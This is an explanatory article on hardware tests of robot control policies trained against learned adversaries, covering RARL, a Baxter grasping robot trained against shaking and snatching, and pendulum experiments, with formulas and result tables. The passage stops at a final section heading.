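# Tests on real robots of policies trained against learned adversaries

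## What a learned adversary is and what a robot test can show

Adversarial training is a method for making a robot's control policy better at handling disturbances. A policy is the rule that turns what the robot senses (joint angles, the tilt of its body, a camera image) into its next action, typically a set of target angles for its motors. Engineers now usually build the policy as a neural network and train it by reinforcement learning, in which a reward function scores the results of the network's actions and an algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Adversarial training adds a second network, the learned adversary, which produces disturbances such as a shove, a shake of the gripper or a false sensor reading. The adversary receives reward when the policy does badly. A policy trained this way should cope better with unexpected disturbances in the physical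 world, but confirming that it does requires tests on a physical robot.

Most of the practice happens in a physics simulator, because reinforcement learning needs so much of it. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) used about 100 million samples to teach a simulated arm to push a puck to a target. At one action every 0.04 seconds, a real arm would take roughly 46 days of non-stop pushing to collect that many, but the simulation took about 8 hours on a 100-core cluster. A simulated arm also can't break itself or hit anyone while it explores. After training, engineers copy the policy onto the real robot, a step called sim-to-real transfer.

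The simulator is always somewhat wrong. *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (Tobin, Fong and colleagues, 2017) lists flexing parts, gears with play in them, wear and tear, and the movement of fluids among the things simulators of the time left out. Roboticists call the total mismatch the reality gap. Learned policies tend to exploit the simulator's errors, so a behaviour that scores well in simulation may be impossible on the robot.

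### The two-player game

The standard formulation comes from Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, a method usually shortened to RARL. Two policies act on the same simulated body at every time step. The protagonist does the task, and the adversary applies a disturbance. With the limit on the adversary written in explicitly, the goal is

$$\max_{\mu}\;\min_{\nu:\,\|a^2_t\|\le\epsilon}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a^1_t,a^2_t)\right]$$

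Here μ is the protagonist's policy and ν is the adversary's. At step t the body is in state $s_t$, the protagonist takes action $a^1_t$, the adversary takes action $a^2_t$, and r is the resulting reward. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. T is the length of the episode, and 𝔼 is an average over random starting states and any randomness in the two policies. The sum inside the brackets is the return. The disturbance bound ε is the largest disturbance the adversary may apply.

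The inner minimum is a given protagonist's return against the most damaging adversary that the bound allows. The outer maximum selects the protagonist for which this return is highest. The training is zero-sum because the protagonist receives r and the adversary receives −r.

If ε is zero, the adversary can do nothing and the method is just ordinary reinforcement learning. If ε is huge, the adversary can always stop the task and the protagonist has nothing to learn from. *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 10,000-newton force on a 50-kilogram robot, which would reveal nothing about how the robot copes with ordinary work. Researchers have to choose a value between these extremes, and a claim that a policy is "robust" means little unless the reader knows which value they chose.

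Some learned adversaries are not zero-sum. Shi and colleagues reward theirs for making a four-legged robot fall, rather than for lowering the robot's reward, because most of a walking robot's reward comes from matching a commanded speed. An adversary could lower that reward by making the robot walk at the wrong speed, without toppling it.

### Training the two in turn

Nobody solves the max-min problem directly for a robot. Pinto and colleagues approximate it by alternating between the players:

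1. Give both networks random starting weights.
2. Freeze the adversary. Run a batch of simulated episodes in which both networks act, record the states, the protagonist's actions and its rewards, and use those records to improve the protagonist. Do this a set number of times.
3. Freeze the protagonist as it now stands. Run fresh episodes, record the adversary's actions and the negated rewards, and improve the adversary in the same way.
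4. Go back to step 2.

Training ran for 100 of these rounds on a simple balancing task and 500 on the harder tasks. The adversary has to keep learning because a protagonist trained against only one fixed opponent can overfit to that opponent's behavior.

The adversary can learn fairly subtle strategies. In one task, the protagonist balances a pole on a moving cart. When the cart is still and the pole leans, the adversary makes the obvious move and pushes the pole further in the direction it leans. When the cart is moving fast and the pole is upright, the adversary pushes in the direction of travel. A backward push would do less harm because the protagonist could respond by slowing the cart, whereas a forward push forces it to speed up and perhaps run out of track.

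Alternating training isn't guaranteed to reach the solution. Wu, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) that the game is guaranteed to have an equilibrium (a pair of policies that neither side can improve on alone) when there are finitely many states and actions, but a robot's joint angles and forces vary continuously. They also cite earlier work in which RARL was unstable even on simple linear problems. In their own simulations of a walker, an unrestrained adversary kept forcing the body into collapsed postures from which the protagonist learned little, and training went better when they weakened the attack in states close to a fall. A disappointing result on a robot could therefore mean that adversarial training doesn't help, or just that the training went badly.

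### Why simulation results leave the question open

The case for RARL rests on the idea that an error in the simulator can be treated as an extra force. This idea comes from H-infinity control, a branch of control theory that designs for worst-case disturbances. If the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, for example, it is as if an extra force opposed the motion of the robot's feet. Pinto and colleagues argue that it is hopeless to list every way reality might differ from the simulator, but that a policy that withstands all forces up to some size should withstand those differences too.

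*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* tested this only in simulation, on a pole and cart, a running "cheetah", a swimmer, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker (the conference version adds an "Ant"). The experimenters trained 50 policies for each task from different random starts. On average, RARL beat ordinary training on the four harder tasks even with no disturbance present. The best single policies were closer, with RARL's best walker scoring 5,854 against 5,418 for ordinary training, and its best swimmer and hopper scoring slightly lower than their ordinary counterparts. When the experimenters changed the body's mass or the floor's friction after training, the RARL policies generally held up better.

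That is decent evidence about one kind of mismatch, in which a known parameter of a known simulator takes a new value. The reality gap also includes effects that no simulator parameter describes. Later in 2017, Peng and colleagues observed that adversarial schemes of this sort had only been shown to transfer between simulators.

A second weakness is that the ordinary training in the comparison involved no disturbances. Some of RARL's advantage may therefore come from practising with disturbances of any kind, and the experiments can't show how much depends on having a network choose them.

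### Domain randomization, the natural comparison

Engineers can instead draw the disturbances at random, which takes less work than training an adversary. In domain randomization, they vary the simulator's settings from one episode to the next, over ranges wide enough that, as Tobin and colleagues put it, the real world may look like just another variation. Tobin and colleagues randomized textures, lighting and camera positions, and trained an object detector on simulated images alone. It was accurate to about 1.5 centimetres on real images.

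Peng and colleagues did the same with physics. Their simulator drew 95 parameters at random, among them the masses of the arm's links, the friction and mass of the puck, sensor noise and the time between actions. If ξ stands for one draw of the parameters and ρ for the distribution it comes from, the goal becomes

$$\max_{\mu}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\rho}\left[\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,\xi\right]\right]$$

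With random draws, a policy is trained to maximise its average success instead of the minimum an adversary looks for. Suppose a certain sideways shove topples a robot when one foot is off the ground, and random draws produce that shove once in a thousand episodes. A policy that never learns to withstand it loses about 0.1% of its average success, but an adversary that found the shove would use it every time. If the shove almost never happens in real life, though, the average may be the better thing to optimise. Shi and colleagues warn that too much adversarial training makes a walking policy over-conservative.

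Randomization already works well on real hardware, so it is hard to beat. Peng and colleagues' best policy, a network with memory, succeeded in 91% of simulated attempts and 89% of 28 hardware trials (scored attempts on the physical robot). The cleanest comparison is between two simpler networks without memory. The one trained with randomization succeeded in about two-thirds of 12 hardware trials, and the one trained without it failed all 10 of its trials. The second network is close to a matched baseline, which is the same policy trained in the same way with only the ingredient under test removed.

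For a learned adversary, a matched baseline is a policy trained the same way but without the adversary. Ideally, it is still trained with random disturbances of the same type and size as the adversary's. Without them, the experiment can't show whether the adversary's learning mattered, which is also the problem with RARL.

Peng and colleagues' arm experiments also give some reason to doubt that forces can substitute for every modelling error. When they stopped randomizing the time between actions, their rough model of control delay, success on the real arm fell from 89% to 29%. It fell to 25% without simulated sensor noise, but only to 64% with the masses of the links fixed. Each figure comes from 12 to 28 trials, so the exact sizes of the drops are uncertain, but delay and noise seem to have mattered a great deal on this robot. A push on the body is a poor imitation of a late command or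 a bad sensor reading. An adversary that can corrupt sensor readings or motor commands can at least produce errors of that sort.

### Adversarial motion priors are something else

A large and popular family of robot-learning methods also has "adversarial" in its name and involves no disturbance whatever. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *AMP*, introduced adversarial motion priors to make animated characters move naturally. The second network here is a discriminator, a judge that looks at a short piece of movement and scores whether it came from recorded reference motion or from the policy. Training pushes its score D towards +1 for the recordings and −1 for the policy's own movement. The policy then receives a style reward:

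$$r^{\text{style}}=\max\left[0,\;1-\tfrac14(D-1)^2\right]$$

The policy receives a reward of 1 for movement that the discriminator scores as real (D = 1) and 0 for movement that it scores as fake (D = −1). The two networks compete, since the policy gains when the discriminator is wrong, but the discriminator never alters the robot's body, commands or sensors.

These policies are easy to confuse with policies trained against a learned adversary because they are often pushed during training too. In *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022) used 4.5 seconds of motion capture to train a real four-legged robot to move in the style of a German Shepherd. The simulator also changed the robot's velocity by up to 1.3 metres per second, but these changes were drawn at random, so they were ordinary domain randomization.

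*ADP* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is more recent and comes even closer to using a learned adversary. Its discriminator judges momentum and foot contact forces instead of joint poses, explicitly to improve recovery from pushes. In simulation, the humanoid stayed up after 91.4% of hard shoves, compared with 73.4% for a motion-prior policy trained with the same push curriculum. The researchers pushed the real robot by hand and presented the result as a qualitative demonstration. The robot's recovery is not evidence about learned adversaries, because no network chose the pushes.

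### Where the adversary acts

Experiments that combine a learned adversary with a physical robot differ in where the adversary acts, and this determines what a hardware trial can show.

An adversary can act on the real machine during training. In *Supervision via Competition* (Pinto, Davidson and Gupta, 2016), for example, a robot tried to shake or snatch objects out of its own grip. Disturbances produced this way are real, so they contain no simulator error. But every attempt takes robot time, and the adversary can only do what the hardware can do.

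The adversary can have more freedom if it exists only in simulation and engineers move the finished protagonist to the robot. A simulated adversary can have what Pinto and colleagues call "super-powers", such as suddenly changing the friction of the floor. On the robot, the adversary is gone, so the experimenters have to supply the disturbances themselves by pushing the robot or loading it with weights, generally without knowing where the policy is weak. A policy that keeps the robot upright can handle those particular disturbances, but its worst case remains unmeasured. Unless a matched baseline faces the same disturbances on the same robot, good performance might be due entirely to a decent simulator and plenty of randomization.

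Researchers can also test a real robot by running the trained adversary against it. Shi and colleagues partly did this with ANYmal, a four-legged robot. Their adversary could distort the controller's estimate of the robot's orientation and send the controller hazardous commands, but the hardware attack left out external forces because they could control those only in simulation. If such an attack makes the robot fall, the weakness is clearly not an artefact of the simulator. The test is less conclusive if the robot stays standing, because an adversary trained in simulation may have missed the real robot's weak points.

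## A grasping robot trained against shaking and snatching

In *Supervision via Competition*, Pinto and colleagues ran both a grasping policy and its learned adversary on one physical robot, a two-armed Baxter, without using a simulator. One arm picked up objects from a table. The adversary then tried to make it drop them by shaking that arm or by using the other arm to pull them away.

A robot that teaches itself to grasp needs an automatic way to label each grasp as good or bad. The usual check was to lift the object and read a force sensor in the gripper, but a bottle dangling by its cap passes that check as easily as one held round the middle. An adversary was added to expose weak grasps like this. If it tries to break the grip after the lift, the dangling bottle will probably fall, and the robot can learn that the grasp was poor.

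### From a picture to a grasp

Most of the training data came from an earlier project on the same type of robot. In *Supersizing Self-supervision*, Pinto and Gupta (2015) had a Baxter make about 50,000 grasps over 700 hours, while people did little more than switch it on and put objects on the table. Typically, the software chose a random point on an object and a random angle, the gripper closed there and rose 20 centimetres, and the force sensor recorded whether the grasp had succeeded. About 8% of these random tries succeeded (3,245 of 40,287).

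Pinto and Gupta used these tries to train a neural network that predicts which grasps will work, and the 2016 experiment kept nearly the same design. The network receives a small square of the camera image, somewhat wider than the gripper, and estimates the chance that a grasp at the centre of the square would succeed. It gives 18 estimates, one for each gripper angle from 0° to 170° in steps of 10°. Half a turn covers every case because the gripper's two fingers are interchangeable. In one of the later tests, the software cut 128 squares out of each image, which gave 128 × 18 = 2,304 candidate grasps, and the robot carried out the one with the highest score.

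The policy makes only one decision per attempt. It can't tighten its fingers or move with a shake, so its only defence against the adversary is to grip the object in a better place. The game is therefore a single exchange, much shorter than in RARL.

### The shaker and the snatcher

The adversary is a second network of the same design with different outputs. Its input is the square patch of the image where the fingers closed, rotated so that the grip always has the same orientation. It gets no readings from the gripper, so it has to use the image alone to predict how the object might come loose.

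The shaking network has 15 outputs, one for each combination of five hand orientations and three directions of shaking. Each output estimates the chance that the shake in question would dislodge the object. The network can't choose how hard to shake. Every shake runs at two cycles per second with an amplitude of 25 millimetres, and these fixed values serve as the disturbance bound. If the motion follows a smooth sine wave, the peak acceleration is

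$$0.025\times(2\pi\times 2)^2\approx 3.9\ \text{m/s}^2$$

or about 40% of the acceleration due to gravity. That is fairly gentle, and a firm grip would survive most of it. Pinto and colleagues therefore tilted the game in the adversary's favour by cutting the gripping force from 35 newtons to 7 while they collected the adversarial data.

The snatching network controls Baxter's other arm and has 36 outputs, one for each combination of nine places to grab the object and four angles. The arm pushes its open gripper onto the held object, closes the gripper and pulls.

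### How the adversary changes the training label

Pinto and colleagues write the aim of the game as

$$\min_{W^p}\Big(L^p(u^p)-\alpha\,\min_{W^a}L^a(u^a)\Big)$$

$W^p$ and $W^a$ are the weights of the protagonist's and the adversary's networks, and $u^p$ and $u^a$ are the networks' actions. The protagonist's loss $L^p$ is 0 if the grasp succeeds and 1 if it fails. The adversary's loss $L^a$ is 0 if it knocks the object loose. The protagonist does best with a grasp that lifts the object and that a well-trained adversary can't break. The parameter α sets how much the adversary's result counts.

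The adversary influences the protagonist through the labels in its training data. In ordinary training, a successful grasp has the label 1 and a failed grasp has the label 0. With the adversary, the label y becomes

$$y=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the grasp failed}\\[2pt] 1-\alpha\,\max_{u}\Phi_A(s_+,u) & \text{if the grasp succeeded}\end{cases}$$

where $\Phi_A(s_+,u)$ is the adversary network's estimate of the chance that action u will dislodge the object, given the picture $s_+$ of the grip. The maximum selects the most dangerous of the 15 shakes or 36 snatches.

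The label depends on the adversary's prediction, regardless of what happened when the robot shook the object. This is useful because the robot can try only one shake on a fresh grip, and the outcome is partly luck. The network can score all 15 shakes based on its training on similar grips. But a poorly trained adversary will produce poor labels.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot can pick up a toy hammer in two ways and that α is 0.5. A grasp at the end of the handle lifts the hammer 90% of the time, but the adversary's best shake has a predicted 80% chance of breaking it. A grasp near the head lifts the hammer only 70% of the time, but the best shake has just a 10% chance of breaking it. A successful handle grasp gets the label 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6, and a successful head grasp gets 1 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.95. Because failed grasps still count as 0, the average labels are:

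- handle: 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54
- head: 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665

The network learns to predict these averages, so the robot grips the hammer near the head. Without the adversary, the averages would be 0.9 for the handle and 0.7 for the head, and the robot would choose the handle. With these numbers, the robot switches to the head once α exceeds about 0.31. It then lifts the hammer less often but holds it more securely when it does. Adversarial training can therefore lower a robot's score on a test that only counts lifts.

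### The data budget

The protagonist started with data from 40,000 grasp attempts in the earlier project. In the first round of adversarial training, the robot grasped objects and randomly shook those it lifted, which gave the shaking network its first examples. From then on, the robot used whichever shake the network rated most likely to succeed. After each round, Pinto and colleagues retrained the adversary and then the protagonist.

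Over three rounds with the shaker, the robot attempted about 9,000 grasps and lifted the object in 2,400 of them, and the shaker dislodged 500 of those. The low lifting rate is partly deliberate, because during training the robot sampled from its candidate grasps instead of always taking the best one. The network trained against the shaker was then trained for two rounds against the snatcher. In about 2,000 more attempts, the robot lifted the object 700 times, and the other arm snatched it away in 200 of those. The whole result therefore depends on about 700 successful grasps that an adversary broke.

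Even 11,000 attempts were slow to collect. The earlier project averaged about 72 grasps an hour with both arms working, and at that rate the attempts would take around 150 hours, not counting the shaking and snatching.

The baseline network was trained without an adversary on 56,000 grasps, compared with 51,000 for the adversarial network. Pinto and colleagues deliberately gave the baseline more grasps because two arms can collect data in parallel when neither is trying to disrupt the other's grasp.

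### What the robot could pick up afterwards

The test used 10 objects that the robot had never seen, with 10 tries each, so every overall percentage is also a number of successes out of 100. A success meant grasping the object and lifting it 30 centimetres. The first version of the test kept the weak 7-newton grip. The objects that improved most between the first column and the last are at the top:

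| Object | No adversary | Shaking, round 1 | Shaking, round 2 | Shaking, round 3 | Snatching, round 1 | Snatching, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water gun 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Water gun 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Soap bottle | 6 | 7 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 10 |
| Slingy box | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Foam bottle | 8 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Turtle toy | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Plush toy | 4 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
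| Tennis pack | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Ring toy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hand tool | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Overall | 47% | 43% | 52% | 58% | 55% | 65% |

The adversarial network overtook the baseline in its second round and finished 18 points ahead. Nine of those 18 extra successes came from the two water guns and four from the soap bottle. The robot failed to lift the ring toy in all 60 tries, regardless of how it was trained.

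Judging by the data counts, the network that reached 43% in the first round had seen only about 3,000 adversarial attempts, all with random shakes. The later improvement fits the idea that learned shakes are more useful for training than random ones. But the later networks also had two or three times as much adversarial data, which could also explain the improvement.

For the second version of the test, Pinto and colleagues raised the grip to its full 35 newtons, put rubber on the fingers and sampled ten times as many squares from each image:

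| Object | No adversary | Shaking | Shaking, then snatching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water gun 2 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Water gun 1 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Soap bottle | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Slingy box | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Foam bottle | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Turtle toy | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Plush toy | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Tennis pack | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Ring toy | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Hand tool | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Overall | 68% | 80% | 82% |

The ring toy went from no successes to a perfect score in every column, so poor grip almost certainly caused its earlier failures. Changing the hardware and the sampling raised the baseline by 21 points, more than the adversary added in either test.

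The network still did better after training against an adversary than without one, which is encouraging because it had learned with a weak grip and was tested with a strong one. The size of the benefit is less certain, because with 100 tries per condition, the uncertainty ranges around 68% and 82% overlap slightly. The snatcher added only two points, which came from two more successful lifts of the turtle toy. Every other object scored the same as it did after training against shaking alone.

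Results for the hand tool got worse instead, falling from 10 successes without an adversary to 6 with one. The trade-off in the hammer example could explain this, if adversarial training moved the robot towards grips that are harder to shake loose but also harder to get. It could also be chance, since results for individual objects varied a lot even without an adversary. The baseline picked up the tennis pack 10 times out of 10 with a weak grip and only 6 times with a strong one. One possible reason for that difference is that the search covered ten times as many candidate grasps. If a network's scores contain errors, a larger search makes it more likely that the highest score belongs to a grasp the network has overrated.

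### Is an opposing arm worth more than a helping arm?

Pinto and colleagues argue that a laboratory with a second arm gains more by making it an opponent than by having it collect extra data. Their main evidence is that 6,000 adversarial examples brought success in the weak-grip test to 52%, while 16,000 extra ordinary examples brought it only to 47%.

But those 6,000 examples came from the shaker, which uses the same arm that made the grasp. Only the snatcher needs a second arm. The evidence for the snatcher is the rise from 58% to 65% with a weak grip, and from 80% to 82% with a strong one, after 2,000 more attempts. The experimenters didn't compare this with starting from the same shaker-trained network and using the second arm to collect ordinary grasps for the same length of time, so the results don't show whether that arm was more useful as an opponent.

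The results give some support to a different claim, that a robot learns more by testing its grasps than by making more of them. If true, this would be useful to anyone with only one robot arm. But two other differences between the adversarial network and the baseline could also explain the gap in their results.

One possible confound is the weak 7-newton grip, which Pinto and colleagues describe as part of the adversarial data collection. At that force, a clumsy grasp often slips during the lift, and the force sensor registers a failure before any adversary acts. If the baseline's data came from a firmer grip, some of the adversarial network's advantage may come from training with a weak grip rather than from the adversary. The first test used the same weak grip, which would favour that network further.

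How the robot chose its practice grasps may also matter. During adversarial training, it favoured grasps that its current network rated highly. Pinto and Gupta had found that such guided practice succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 8% for random grasping, and that its failures were especially useful for training because the network had rated those grasps too highly. A baseline already trained on 40,000 random grasps would gain more from 16,000 guided grasps than from another 16,000 random ones.

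A matched baseline would have used the same 11,000 attempts, weak grip and guided choice of grasps, but no shaking or snatching. A second baseline would have used random shakes throughout.

### A lifting test is not an attack

The 82% measures how well the robot lifts unfamiliar objects, since nobody shook the arm or tried to take the object during the final tests. Lifting puts some strain on a grip, particularly at 7 newtons, where an object held far from its centre of mass tends to rotate and slip. Better lifting is therefore indirect evidence of steadier grips, but it can't show how much more shaking they would withstand.

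The training records don't settle this either. The shaker broke about 21% of the grips it attacked, but that figure combines all three rounds. Even a round-by-round count would be hard to interpret, because the shaker and the grasps were improving together. A direct test would have applied the same set of shakes to objects held by each network and counted how many fell.

*Robot Learning via Human Adversarial Games* (2019), a later paper that Pinto co-authored, included a test of this kind, but only in simulation. It compared a Baxter that had practised alone with one trained against a learned adversary and one trained against people who disturbed its grip. The experimenters scored the grasps with and without a random disturbance afterwards. Training against people made the grasps more robust than practising alone, but there was no significant difference between training against people and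 training against the learned adversary.

*Adversarial Skill Learning for Robust Manipulation* (2020) also used an opposing arm, and scored the protagonist while the opponent was active. In its DoubleArmPick environment, one arm tries to pick up a block while an adversarial arm gets in its way. The opponent often couldn't reach the block first, so it learned to stretch across the table and obstruct the protagonist. Against this opponent, the adversarially trained protagonist succeeded about 50% of the time and an ordinarily trained one about 30%. When the opposing arm moved at random, the two did about equally well. The benefit was therefore specific to opponents that had learned to interfere, which few working robots will face.

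### Later grasping robots

No independent group appears to have published a repeat of the 2016 experiment on a physical robot. The closest later work tested on hardware is *GraspARL* (Wu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022), which moved the adversary into simulation and gave it control of the object. The researchers trained a robot arm to pick things up from a moving plate while a learned "mover" steered the plate away. Running away is much easier than grasping, so they abandoned zero-sum training and gave the arm extra reward for getting its gripper around the object. They also saved old versions of the mover and later retrained the arm against a random selection of them, because the arm had been overfitting to the latest version.

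In simulation, an arm that had practised only on targets moving in straight lines, waves and circles did worse on unfamiliar paths than one trained against the adversarial mover. Removing the mover hurt performance more than removing any other single part of the method. In the test on a real Franka arm, the target sat on a small programmable car that wandered across a desk at about 5 centimetres per second. The arm picked up a meat can in 4 of 5 tries and a mustard bottle in 3 of 5.

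Wu and colleagues ran no other policy on the real arm, so these ten tries can't show whether the adversary helped. The car was also slow, moving at about a third of the arm's training speed of 15 centimetres per second. In simulation, a system with no adversary still did well at that ratio. The trials mainly show that the policy could run on a real robot with a real camera.

*Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (Goel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides better hardware evidence. Its method searches for small changes in an object's shape that make an existing policy fail. A program makes a set of deformed versions of the object, runs the policy on each in a simulator, keeps the shapes with the lowest success rates and varies them again. The team then 3D-printed two of the worst shapes for a plug-insertion task and tried each 40 times on a physical arm. Success fell from 90% with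 the normal plug to 22.5% and 55% with these shapes.

The researchers next retrained a separate copy of the policy on each bad shape, together with the normal plug, entirely in simulation. On the real arm, success on the bad shapes rose to 90% and 82.5%, while the two copies scored 85% and 95% on the normal plug. Unlike the Baxter experiment, this test compared performance on hardware before and after retraining, under the disturbance itself. The result is limited, though, because each copy faced the same bad shape it had trained on, and a new search against the retrained policy might have found another shape that defeated it. The method also has no learned adversary in the sense used for Baxter, since the search runs against a fixed policy and no second network improves alongside it.

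Goel and colleagues also attacked a grasping network. Printed adversarial versions of a mustard bottle and a screwdriver cut its success on a real arm from 80% to 30% and from 90% to 35%, over 20 tries per object, but they didn't retrain the network. In simulated grasping tests, optimised shapes reduced success by 76.3% relative to the normal objects, only somewhat more than the 65.1% reduction from random deformations of the same selected parts. In *AdvGrasp*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2025) also deform objects to make them harder to lift and hold, and check the results in the real world, but they don't train a more robust policy either.

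Other recent projects use the word "adversarial" for disturbances that no network chooses. In *Adversarial Data Collection* (2025), people deliberately disturb the task while a human operator demonstrates it to the robot. *HyperSim* (Dong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses random disturbances. When the gripper in the simulator gets close to its target, the object jumps 2 to 20 centimetres along each axis and turns to a random angle. A motion planner then computes a recovery, which the policy learns to imitate.

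Adding these random jumps to the training data also helped a real humanoid robot that sorted objects between bins. In 20 trials per policy with people disturbing the task, the share completed at the first attempt was 25% without the jumps and 60% with them. The difference is seven trials, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain. Still, training against a learned adversary for this kind of task would have to raise the share above 60% to justify the extra work.

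## Pendulums, arms and hands: smaller hardware tests from 2019 to 2022

The Baxter experiment scored grasps by lifting objects, so it did not measure how well the grasps withstood shaking. Pendulums are better suited to testing resistance to disturbances, because an experimenter can add a weight to the rod or hit it with a motor and watch whether the controller recovers. In *Adversary A3C for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Gu, Jia and Choset (2019) built a pendulum rig to test their training method, AR-A3C, in this way.

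### A pendulum with two motors

The pendulum is a 500-millimetre aluminium rod weighing 271 grams. The controller has to swing it up from rest and balance it upright. The protagonist's motor is too weak to lift the rod directly, so the controller must swing it back and forth at least three times to build up energy. A second motor on the same axis applies the adversary's disturbances.

At each step the reward is

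$$r=-(\theta^2+0.1\,\dot\theta^2+0.001\,a^2)$$

where θ is the angle from upright, $\dot\theta$ is the speed of rotation and a is the protagonist's action. The best possible reward is 0, for a rod that stands upright and still with the motor idle.

AR-A3C builds on A3C, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that runs several copies of a task at once (two in this case) and pools what they learn. Each copy has an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts the reward still to come. If an action turns out better than the critic predicted, the algorithm makes the actor more likely to repeat it. AR-A3C gives the adversary an actor and a critic too. The training is zero-sum and repeats this loop:

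1. Both actors receive the pendulum's angle and speed, and each chooses a torque.
2. The two torques add together and move the pendulum.
3. After a batch of steps, the algorithm updates both players from the same data.

Gu and colleagues updated both the protagonist and the adversary from each batch, instead of in turn as RARL does. This halves the number of episodes needed, which is especially useful on hardware. They also capped the adversary's torque, tuning the cap by hand until the protagonist got plenty of practice but could still do the task.

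Training began with 1,500 episodes in simulation and continued for about 300 on the rig. In an earlier attempt to train from scratch on the rig, the pendulum was spinning so wildly after 300 episodes that the experimenters had to limit its speed, and the motors overheated after half an hour of continuous use.

The baseline was ordinary A3C. During its training, the adversary's motor stayed attached but applied no torque, so both controllers learned with the same friction. This makes the baseline a closer match than the one in the Baxter experiment.

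In the first hardware test, Gu and colleagues fixed weights of 20 to 80 grams to the end of the rod. For a uniform rod hung from one end, 80 grams at the tip increases gravity's torque by about 59% and the moment of inertia by about 89%. AR-A3C and the baseline performed about equally well with no added weight. As the weight increased, the baseline soon stopped working, while AR-A3C earned much more reward on average. In the second test, the adversary's motor struck the pendulum. AR-A3C quickly brought it upright again, while the baseline spun it for a long time before doing so.

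The paper presents these results as graphs of reward, without success rates, so the size of the benefit is hard to judge. The tests with added weights are better evidence than the tests with blows, because the adversary had applied only torques during training. The blows came from the same motor that had disturbed AR-A3C throughout its training, which gave AR-A3C an obvious advantage. As in the RARL experiments, the baseline was trained without disturbances, so training with random torques might have worked just as well.

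### Calculating the worst disturbance

For a machine as simple as a pendulum, the worst disturbance can be calculated, without training a network to find it. *Robust Value Iteration for Continuous Control Tasks* (Lutter, Mannor and colleagues, 2021) does this using the value function V(x), the total future reward expected when the controller starts from state x, a list of positions and speeds. V is highest when the pendulum is balanced. The controller pushes the pendulum toward states with higher V, while the worst disturbance pushes it in the direction in which V falls fastest.

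Suppose the state changes at the rate

$$\dot x=a(x)+B(x)\,u+\xi$$

where a(x) is the motion that would happen anyway, B(x)u is the effect of the motor command u, and ξ is the disturbance. The value then changes at the rate $\nabla V\cdot\dot x$, where the gradient ∇V points in the steepest uphill direction. The disturbance affects only the term $\nabla V\cdot\xi$. If its length can't exceed the bound α, this term is lowest when ξ points directly against the gradient at full strength:

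$$\xi^*=-\alpha\,\frac{\nabla V}{\|\nabla V\|}$$

For example, if the gradient were (3, 4) and the bound were 0.5, the worst disturbance would be (−0.3, −0.4), which would lower the value at a rate of 2.5.

Lutter and colleagues derived similar formulas for disturbances to the motor command, the observed state and physical parameters such as mass, although the formulas for the last two need an approximation. They let each parameter be wrong by up to 15%. They also randomly varied the strength of the other disturbances so the controller wouldn't overfit to a single worst case.

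A neural network represents V. The algorithm samples states from across the whole range and simulates a short stretch from each, using the best action and the worst disturbances. It then adjusts the network to match the resulting rewards and repeats these steps. Training happens entirely in simulation, using the manufacturer's equations for the machine.

The team tested the finished controllers on a physical cart-pole with a 127-gram pendulum and a physical Furuta pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm with a 24-gram pendulum hanging from its end. The table gives rewards on the unmodified machines, and values closer to zero are better. SAC and PPO are standard reinforcement-learning algorithms.

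| Training method | Cart-pole success | Cart-pole reward | Furuta success | Furuta reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value iteration, worst-case disturbances | 100% | −74.1 | 100% | −278.0 |
| Value iteration, no disturbances | 73.3% | −143.7 | 100% | −82.1 |
| SAC with domain randomization | 40% | −296.4 | 100% | −92.3 |
| PPO with domain randomization | 40% | −143.8 | 100% | −80.6 |

The second row is a good matched baseline, but the gap on the cart-pole may be only four trials, since the published success rates are all consistent with 15 trials per controller. A variant of the undisturbed method, which learned only from states it had visited, also succeeded every time on the cart-pole but never on the Furuta pendulum.

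The difference was clearer when the experimenters changed the pendulum's mass. On the Furuta pendulum, the controller trained with worst-case disturbances followed almost the same path with every weight. The controller trained without disturbances made several failed swings before succeeding once the added weight reached 3 grams, about an eighth of the pendulum's mass. The controllers trained with domain randomization began to fail on both machines. The worst-case controller also failed slightly more often on the cart-pole when the pendulum was heavier.

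The controller's poor reward of −278 on the unmodified Furuta pendulum is a side effect of how it achieves robustness, which is by applying close to full power as soon as the pendulum strays from the planned path. On the cart-pole, this helps to overcome friction in the drive. On the Furuta pendulum, small delays in the control loop make the strong corrections arrive late, so the pendulum chatters back and forth while balancing. Training didn't include delay as a disturbance. Making a controller more robust to every disturbance within its bound can evidently make it more sensitive to one outside that bound.

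### Does a pendulum need a learned adversary?

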